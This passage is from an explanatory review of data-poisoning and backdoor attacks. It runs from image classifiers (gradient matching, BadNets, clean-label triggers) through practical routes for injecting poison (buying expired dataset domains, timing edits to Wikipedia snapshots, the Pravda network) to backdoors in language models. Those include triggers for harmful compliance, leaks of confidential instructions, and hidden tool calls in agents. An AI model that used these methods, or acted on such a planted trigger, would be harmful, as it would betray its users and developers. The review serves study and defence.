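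The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Matching their lengths as well would be impractical, because those lengths change a lot during training.

The attacker starts with a clean trained network, picks $P$ images from the class $y_{\text{adv}}$, and adjusts their pixels over 250 steps. No pixel value may change by more than the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, measured on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker runs this process from eight random starts and keeps the set of images with the lowest $B$. This method avoids the two-level problem of retraining the model for every change in the poison.

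Geiping and colleagues prove that if the angle between the gradients on the poisoned training data and on the mislabelled target stays below 90 degrees by some margin, and the training steps are small enough, every step also lowers the loss on the mislabelled target. The first condition is hard to guarantee because the attacker aligns the gradients at a single setting of the parameters, while the learner starts elsewhere and passes through many others. In their experiments, however, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data.

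With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and $\varepsilon=16$, the attack succeeded against 90% of newly trained ResNet-18 networks. The feature-collision objective succeeded against 1.25% in the same framework. On ImageNet, which has over a million images, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned and $\varepsilon=8$. Preparing that poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, whereas MetaPoison, an earlier attack that simulates several training steps, would have needed more than 500 days.

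There is less evidence that such poisoning works against commercial systems. Geiping and colleagues uploaded one poisoned ImageNet dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model without revealing its design. The model ranked the attacker's label first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them.

### Backdoors

Targeted poisoning causes an error on an input the attacker chose before training. A backdoor lets the attacker choose the input later, but the attacker must then add the trigger to it.

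Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. A malicious trainer copies some training images and gives each copy a small mark and a wrong label. In the MNIST digit experiments, the mark was one bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the genuine images. Gu and colleagues tried the single pixel on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.91% of marked images received the attacker's label. The attack worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set. Some runs also needed changes to the training settings, which someone who only supplies data can't make.

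They then trained a detector on 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs, with a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger. The network classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs went from 90.0% to between 87.1% and 90.2%. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a customer who checked the accuracy of each class might well have noticed the drop.

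Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer that were active only when a trigger was present. This helps to explain how the network could handle clean images normally and still react to the trigger. The reaction partly survived when they retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a model derived from a clean network scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

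A trigger can be a physical object. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though they tested only one photograph. The triggers in the training data were digital squares pasted on without matching the angle of the sign, so the physical trigger did not have to match them exactly. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes triggers shaped like eyeglass frames for face recognition, but Shafahi and colleagues point out that some checkpoints don't let people wear accessories.

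The mislabelled copies in BadNets would not survive a careful review. Simply adding the trigger to correctly labelled images does little, because the model can recognise a cat by its ordinary features and has no need of the mark. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, describe two ways round this. The clean-label backdoor attack first makes the cat harder to recognise. It changes the base image to

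$$b+\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(b+\delta),y\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label and the limit on $\delta$ keeps the change small. The attacker then adds the patch, which has become one of the easier ways to predict the label. With 500 poisons, 1% of CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 86% of the time in its original setting.

The hidden-trigger attack keeps the patch out of the training set, so the patch appears only on inputs that the attacker submits later. It uses feature collision, but each poison imitates the features of an image that carries the patch. The attack's success rate was 69% with 800 poisons (1.6% of the data) and an 8-by-8-pixel patch, which covered a sixteenth of the image. With a 3-by-3-pixel patch, the rate dropped to 20%.

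### Poisoning one group

A subpopulation attack targets one kind of input, a scope between a single input and the whole population. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines its success by target damage, the rise in error on unseen members of the chosen group, and collateral damage, the rise in error on everyone else. The attacker doesn't have to alter any input after training, and the poison also affects group members whom the attacker has never seen.

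The attacker trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target model, on separate data from the same source, then sorts those examples into 100 clusters by the surrogate's last-layer features. The attacker picks a cluster, gives examples from it a wrong label and adds them to the target's training set.

Adding 126 planted images to 25,000 genuine ones raised a large pretrained network's error on the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 cluster by 74 points. If that cluster holds about 1% of the data, this lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.7 points. In attacks on the five worst-hit clusters, accuracy on the rest of the data fell by an average of 1.3 points. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the model sorts by gender, adding 29 planted images to 7,000 genuine ones raised the error on one cluster by 50 points.

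The attack also works on tabular data. UCI Adult contains census records from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. With two planted records for each real one in the targeted cluster, error rose by 67 percentage points in the worst-hit cluster. An attacker can also choose a group by its recorded attributes. At the same ratio, accuracy for Black women with a high-school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

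These are the worst-hit groups out of many, so an attacker targeting a particular group may do much less damage. Knowing the model also matters. When Jagielski and colleagues built the CIFAR-10 clusters with a network other than the one under attack, target damage was mostly 15 or 16 points.

They also prove that some learners are vulnerable on every dataset. The theorem assumes two possible labels, data that fall into $k$ separate groups, and a learner whose decision about each group depends only on the examples in it. For any dataset of $n$ examples, an attacker can then plant at most $n/k$ examples and make the learner return its unpoisoned model less than half the time.

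The idea resembles Kearns and Li's argument. At least one of the groups has no more than $n/k$ genuine examples. If the attacker copies each example in that group with the opposite label, the genuine and planted sets are the same size, and the learner can do no better than chance at picking the genuine one. With 25,000 examples in 100 groups, 250 planted examples are enough.

The theorem covers nearest-neighbour classifiers, but neural networks fit its assumptions only approximately. In the experiments, no group fell to zero accuracy even when poison outnumbered its genuine members two to one. The proof also covers only automatic defences. A person who checks the model on carefully labelled examples from each group has information that the learner in the theorem lacks, although they would need to know which groups to check.

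### The same attacks under common conditions

Most of these results come from the attacks' inventors, who each chose their own network, training method and perturbation budget. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced four attacks on CIFAR-10 in roughly their original settings, then changed one condition at a time. The table gives success rates in percent, mostly from 100 trials each.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
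|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard training with random crops and flips | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 under attack | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Perturbation budget of 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pretraining on separate data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Network design unknown to attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
| Target image mirrored | 7 | 40 | – | – |

The 88 and 86 further down the table are unchanged because those original settings already met the condition. The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12% for the convex polytope attack under standard training, but the fall is steep with either figure.

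The last row matters for physical targets because a car never looks exactly the same in two photographs. Mirroring the picture was enough to defeat most feature-collision attacks.

The percentage of poisoned data is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. With the share fixed at 1%, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% with 500 training images to 26% with 50,000, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. A small share of the whole dataset can also be a large share of one class. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes holds about 0.1% of the images, so the 0.05% poisoned in the gradient-matching experiment was about half of the class it drew on. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names, the largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results.

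They then ran six attacks on a common benchmark. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons and a budget of 8, gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time and the other five attacks between 0.7% and 2.7%. In transfer learning, a later version of the convex polytope attack succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the feature extractor and 8.5% when the attacker didn't.

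Some of this fragility comes from the design of the early attacks and can be fixed. In Geiping and colleagues' tests, random crops and flips cut gradient matching's success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate rose to 91% when the attacker applied the same crops and flips while preparing the poison. Poison made with a mixture of surrogate networks also worked on a wider range of network designs. The benchmark is good evidence that many published success rates were too high for realistic conditions, but much weaker evidence that a determined attacker would fail.

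### Results since 2025

The amount of poison needed for a backdoor has kept falling. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates a trigger from a formula, without a surrogate model or any of the learner's data. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 95.72% of the time with 20 correctly labelled poisons, or 0.04% of the training set, and a trigger that changed pixel values by at most 10 out of 255. BadNets used wrong labels and poisoned 10% of the data, although on different images. On IN-100, a 100-class image set, poisoning 0.4% of the data gave over 83% success with no loss of clean accuracy. If the classes are of equal size and all the poison is in one of them, it makes up 40% of that class, so the CIFAR-10 result is more worrying. The attack's inventors reported both success rates themselves.

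One poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in simpler models. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves this for both model types, and in its experiments the poisoned models gave the attacker's answer on every triggered input. The proofs may require a poisoned example much larger in magnitude than any genuine one, but on three real datasets, including the tabular sets Spambase and Parkinsons, one within the normal range was enough. Accuracy on ordinary inputs sometimes fell modestly, and the attack was weaker when the attacker knew less.

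Other attackers may be able to change labels but not images. Their trigger has to be a feature that already occurs in the data, so $\pi$ is no longer zero and the backdoor lowers accuracy somewhat on genuine inputs. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a generative network to find natural features distinctive enough for a model to learn from very few changed labels. They kept the loss of accuracy below 1% across six datasets.

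*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) criticises the way researchers measure targeted attacks, arguing that an average over random targets mixes easy cases with hard ones. A success rate of 26% could mean that every target is at moderate risk, or that a quarter of them are almost defenceless and the rest are nearly safe. The paper finds that tracking a clean model's predictions for an input during training helps to tell easy targets from hard ones. An attacker who is free to choose a target can use this to pick an easy one, and a defender can use it to decide which inputs need extra protection.

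## How poisoned data gets into real training sets

In the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. Real attackers have to find a way to get it there, and Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a very large literature skips this step. The difficulty depends on who can write to a data source, who checks it, and when the learner copies it.

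### The routes

Web pages are the easiest source to write to because anyone can put up a site. Many language-model developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new crawl of roughly 2 billion pages each month. Nobody reviews the pages before they enter the archive, so any checking happens when a developer filters its own copy. Some filters target known campaigns. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual language model, reports removing Russian propaganda sites sanctioned under EU law.

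Technical accidents can also affect what gets into training sets. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, looked for pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms that distribute state media under other names. Many of the sites were in Common Crawl, but the archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text because the sites load their articles with a script, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts.

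Anyone can edit a public encyclopedia such as Wikipedia. Volunteers check the edits, but mostly after publication. People who build training sets copy the text from periodic snapshots, so a false statement only has to be on the page when the snapshot is taken.

The maintainer of a shared dataset decides what to include, but the data itself may be hosted on thousands of websites that the maintainer doesn't control. People also publish trained models on model hubs for others to download. A downloaded model may have learned a backdoor from data that its new owner never sees, and Gu and colleagues showed in a traffic-sign experiment that such a backdoor can partly survive retraining.

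User feedback gives outsiders some control over labels. Someone who marks a message as "not spam" or rates a chatbot's answer may be labelling a training example. One person's vote has little effect among millions, so an attacker needs many accounts, and the operator can give less weight to accounts that behave oddly. The attacker also can't see when the operator retrains the model, or on which votes.

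Hired annotators usually choose the labels but not the examples. Companies can check their work by giving the same example to several people or mixing in examples with known answers. These checks catch careless workers more easily than a group that has agreed on a wrong answer, or one person who mislabels only a rare kind of input. Annotators who write example answers for a language model have more freedom, because they supply the whole example.

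Insiders can change the data after everyone else has checked it. Carlini and colleagues exclude insiders from their threat model and assume that maintainers are honest, though they note that a compromised maintainer could give different data to different users.

### Links whose content changes

Large image datasets are often distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with a caption for each. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing them would raise copyright and privacy problems, so each user downloads them from the original sites. The image at an address can change after the maintainer compiles the list, so a user may receive a different image from the one the maintainer saw. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for the attack that exploits this difference.

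An attacker can change the images at a web address without breaking into the site. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can register the name and serve new images from the old addresses, while the captions stay the same.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and counted those that had expired and were for sale. The table gives their 2023 figures. The last column is the share of images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most images per dollar.

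| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains (%) | Buyable for $1,000 (%, at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04 | 0.08 |
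| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70 | 0.17 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51 | 0.61 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48 | 0.32 |

The paper's main text gives a slightly different range for the last column, 0.02% to 0.79%. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000. For LAION-400M, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000, for $60.

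The attack reaches only people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domain. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's image URLs on their domains and at least half of its requests to their domains were for that dataset. Even by this strict rule, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

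They then tested whether so little control is enough to poison a model, replacing images only in their own copy of LAION-400M. For each target, such as "apple", they used one unrelated picture to replace 1,000 images whose captions mentioned it. A model trained to match pictures with captions learned the false association for six of ten pictures, although each made up only 0.00025% of the dataset. In a second test, they replaced images whose captions the dataset marked as unsafe. An image generator's safety filter then wrongly flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as sexual or otherwise unsuitable.

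To check whether anyone had already done this, Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed both owner and images. They found one in CC-3M, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a few thousand of the millions of domains that hosted at least one changed image.

### Edits that a snapshot preserves

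The paper's second attack, frontrunning, requires control of a page for only a few minutes. When Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia, it took snapshots on fixed dates twice a month, and its software went through the articles in a regular order over most of a day. An attacker could therefore use earlier snapshots to estimate when the software would reach a given article, and edit it shortly before. The snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer undid it soon afterwards.

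An attacker has to edit a Wikipedia article shortly before the snapshot, because a late edit misses it and an early one gives volunteers time to remove the false text. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history to measure how quickly people reverse bad edits, without making any edits themselves. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour, and the researchers could predict the time of the snapshot to within roughly an hour. From these two figures, they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of articles.

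This estimate makes conservative assumptions about timing, but its other assumptions favour the attacker. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts, so nobody could vandalise millions of articles on schedule. A targeted attacker would need to edit only a few articles, and could try the same ones again at each snapshot.

Smaller Wikipedias were often easier to poison, because their snapshots take less time and are more predictable. The estimated share that an attacker could poison was higher than for English in 22 of 35 other languages, and the highest was 25.3%. Models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, since there is less other text.

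### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the vulnerability before publishing. Six of the datasets now come with a hash of each image, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file does, and the most popular download tool can check it. The check is optional because requiring exact matches can discard much of a dataset. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million, a third of the dataset, matched their original files, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded images.

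Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem. Carlini and colleagues suggested visiting articles in random order, or holding each snapshot until trusted moderators had corrected it, but their paper doesn't report that Wikipedia adopted either measure.

The paper's reviewers objected that the first attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. They seem to have the stronger argument, since three more datasets were released without hashes after their paper first came out. Domains also keep expiring, so any unprotected list that people still download is probably more exposed now than it was in 2023.

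### Tay and the Gmail filter

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, in March 2016 and advertised that it would learn from its conversations. Within a day users had it posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability but did not explain how the attack worked. Tay posted some of the worst messages because users told it to repeat what they wrote, which requires no learning, so it is uncertain how much of the attack was data poisoning.

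Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These spammers wanted the filter to accept spam, whereas the dictionary attack on SpamBayes aimed to make it block legitimate mail. Bursztein's account shows that they tried to poison the filter, but it doesn't establish that they got more spam through, and only Google has the data.

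### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites, unrelated to the Russian newspaper, that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives its size as 150 sites and 3.6 million articles, copied from state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, proposed that the articles were really aimed at machines, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

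The evidence for this motive was at first indirect. The American Sunlight Project recalls in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that the sites were so awkward for human visitors that they seemed more likely to be meant for automated systems. Leaked documents have since given firmer evidence about a different operation. In *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, Lautman relays Bloomberg's report that the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor, planned to build reference websites specifically for developers to scrape into AI datasets. The plans don't show whether this worked.

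A chatbot can repeat a Pravda story for two reasons. The story may have been in its training data and changed the model's parameters, which is training-data poisoning. Or the chatbot may have searched the web while answering, found the page and summarised it. In that case the search results are poisoned rather than the training data, so the model is unchanged and the operator can fix the problem by blocking the site. Poisoning search results works on any model that relies on the pages it finds.

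Reports often confuse the data a chatbot was trained on with the data it retrieves when answering. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from a Russian disinformation network and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data, but the NewsGuard statement quoted in the article is about "retrieved data".

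Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting answers that mentioned a claim in order to debunk it. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The citations came when the question matched an obscure story that few outlets other than Pravda had covered, and never when it concerned a widely reported claim. They conclude that the cause is a data void, a topic on which reliable sources are scarce, and that there is little evidence of grooming.

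Their results explain the citations well but are weaker evidence about training. A model doesn't normally cite what it learned in training, so counting citations mostly measures search. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited Pravda. Those answers could have come from training data or other websites, or Gemini could have made them up, and the study doesn't show which. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help separate the effects of training from those of search.

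Studies from 2026 report higher rates, but they too mostly concern search. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The researchers chose topics with a data void, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary questions. Demos, a British think tank, examined 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six supported claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Demos warns of "RAG poisoning", in which someone places false material on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model search results to answer from.

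DFRLab's audit provides the best evidence about training. It found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. These articles are a tiny share of the archive, but they could be a large share of its material on an obscure topic. Many developers use Common Crawl, though they may filter out the articles before training.

DFRLab tested whether propaganda gets past that stage by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of known articles and checking whether it continued them word for word. This is a Meta model without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. It reproduced almost all of a 2023 article about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable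 Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

DFRLab couldn't usefully test Pravda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer. A model that can continue an RT article has memorised it, but it may still answer a question about the laboratories correctly. Pravda's influence on search-based answers is well documented, but the claim that training on its articles has changed a model's answers about the news remains unproven.

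### The movement to poison AI

By 2026, some opponents of AI were openly urging people to poison future training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes calls to flood the web with misleading text, and artists using a tool called Nightshade to alter images before they go online. Supporters hope that worse models will discourage companies from scraping creative work. An essay reposted in SoylentNews' *Is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?* compares the practice to workers' sabotage in past labour disputes. It notes that individuals who poison data could be breaking computer-misuse laws in Britain or the United States, though their legal position is unclear.

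TechRadar reports no measured effect on any commercial model, so for now this is an attempted attack at most. The essay encourages readers by citing the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model of any size, but that experiment planted a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish only after a trigger. Making a chatbot worse at everything is availability poisoning, which usually takes a much larger share of the data. Scattered jokes and false facts also contradict each other, and developers already filter out much low-quality text. A smaller group that agreed on one false claim about an obscure subject would have a better chance, because there would be little genuine text to outweigh it.

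## Poisoning large language models

For some poisoning attacks on large language models, the percentage of the corpus that an attacker controls is the wrong measure of the attacker's power. Early work on poisoning pretraining data used this measure and so assumed, at least implicitly, that a large corpus dilutes the poison. On that assumption, a few hundred documents should have no effect in a corpus of hundreds of billions of words.

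### The fixed-percentage assumption

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poison in the pretraining data still affects a model after its developer has turned it into a chatbot. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then with direct preference optimization (DPO) on preferences between pairs of answers.

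Three of the four attacks were backdoors. When the trigger appeared, the model was supposed to output gibberish, repeat the text it had been given (which could expose a company's confidential instructions), or comply with a harmful request. The fourth attack had no trigger and was meant to give the model false beliefs. Every attack except the one meant to make the model comply with harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor was the most robust and persisted even when the attacker controlled only 0.001% of the data.

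The number of tokens in a 0.1% share grows with the corpus, reaching 11 billion for a corpus of 11 trillion. If attackers needed to poison a fixed share, the largest models would be the hardest to poison. Zhang and colleagues' experiment couldn't test this, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. A share of 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens, so the results couldn't show whether the share or the amount was responsible.

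### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew, so the poisoned share fell. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a given amount of computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that much text, giving eight combinations of model and corpus. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

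The planted behaviour was Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. To measure it, the researchers used perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A model that found 50 tokens equally likely at every step would have a perplexity of 50. Souly and colleagues sampled continuations of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the level at which the text is noticeably degraded.

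The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The backdoor also tended to appear after models had seen about the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of model size, especially in the runs with 500.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

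$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00016\%.$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus. The attack worked equally well on the largest corpus, where their share was more than 20 times smaller. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest corpus would have had to supply about 155,000 such documents. Zhang and colleagues' lowest rate also looks less different as an amount, because 0.001% of 100 billion tokens is a million tokens, a little over twice what Souly and colleagues used.

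The toy spam filter helps explain why dilution can fail. Eighteen planted messages gave the invented string "xq7" a score of 0.062, which made it strong evidence of legitimate mail. Suppose the filter learns from 10,000 messages of each kind instead of 100. The planted messages fall from 8% of the data to less than 0.1%, but none of the extra mail contains "xq7", so its score barely changes. It is now 0.053, slightly better for the attacker. The extra mail does make a common word like "meeting" harder to poison. If the word stays equally common, 4,000 legitimate messages now contain it, and the attacker needs about 6,300 planted messages, instead of 64, to push it past even odds.

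A language model doesn't count words the way this filter does, so the experiment was still necessary. But a rare trigger causes the same problem for the model, because more clean text adds no information about what should follow the trigger.

### Counting training steps

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Full pretraining runs are expensive, so they took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published its intermediate states, and resumed its training with poison mixed in. Again, the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, predicted success. They also resumed training from three points, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each update of its parameters. Four batches made entirely of poison were enough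 to plant the backdoor each time, although the last version of the model had trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

The number of poisoned examples explained most of the result, but not all of it. The attack needed more poisoned examples when the researchers put more of them in each batch. They hypothesize that the model has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. Training averages the gradients in a batch and then takes a single step, so many poisoned examples in one batch produce only one update. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so 1,024 poisoned examples last for ten steps if they make up a tenth of each batch, but only two if they make up half.

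The team left this hypothesis for others to test, and they saw the effect only at densities that a real attack would be unlikely to reach. If 250 documents were scattered through a web corpus, nearly all of them would land in separate batches. The number of documents would then nearly equal the number of poisoned steps, which would explain why simply counting documents works so well.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

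The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller than web corpora. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also trained the language-switching backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The backdoor's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

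Curves fitted to these results suggest that the number of poisoned examples required grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By that formula, a dataset a hundred times larger would require only a handful more, though Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit nearly as well. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made much more difference. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. This fits the hypothesis about gradient steps, since fewer steps should be needed when each one is larger.

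*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a more complicated behaviour. Its 161 fine-tuning runs tried to plant hidden tool calls in Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba that can act as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. A run counted as a success if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Adding clean data didn't prevent the attack.

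Clean data also kept the behaviour conditional on the trigger in these runs. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour appeared even without the trigger, so a developer could catch it without knowing what the trigger was. An attacker may therefore fail to plant this backdoor with too few poisoned examples, or may expose it with too many.

### How far the result reaches

The figure of 250 applies only to making a model produce gibberish. That is about the simplest goal an attacker could have, because the model only has to stop producing sensible text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the experiment did not plant a more damaging backdoor, such as one that steals data. The thresholds in *SilentCall* suggest that complicated behaviour needs more examples, although they come from fine-tuning and aren't directly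 comparable with the figure of 250.

The largest model in the experiment, at 13 billion parameters, is also far smaller than the leading models. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant while the clean data grew more than 20 times, so a sudden change just beyond that range is unlikely. But a corpus of 11 trillion tokens would be 42 times as large as the largest one in the experiment, and a developer training a model on it would filter the text and train in several stages.

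Not everything posted on the web ends up in a training corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to post comments on between 100,000 and a million web pages to get 250 documents through collection and filtering. An attacker could automate this, but it is a much bigger job than writing 250 documents.

Dilution does still protect a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of small language models, one clean and one with a share $\varepsilon$ of its training tokens corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law,

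$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

so the damage shrank as the share did. An attacker with a fixed supply of bad text would do less general harm to a model with a larger corpus.

The measured values of the exponent $a$ were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and during training. This was unexpected, because $a$ should be 2 if the training loss is smooth. In that case, a small share $\varepsilon$ of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the loss rises with the square of that distance because the clean model is at a minimum, where the slope is zero. Halder and colleagues show mathematically that data with many extreme values can produce fractional exponents, but they offer this only as a hypothesis about real language models.

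### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor immediately after pretraining. Users normally use a model only after post-training, so an attacker also needs the backdoor to survive that stage.

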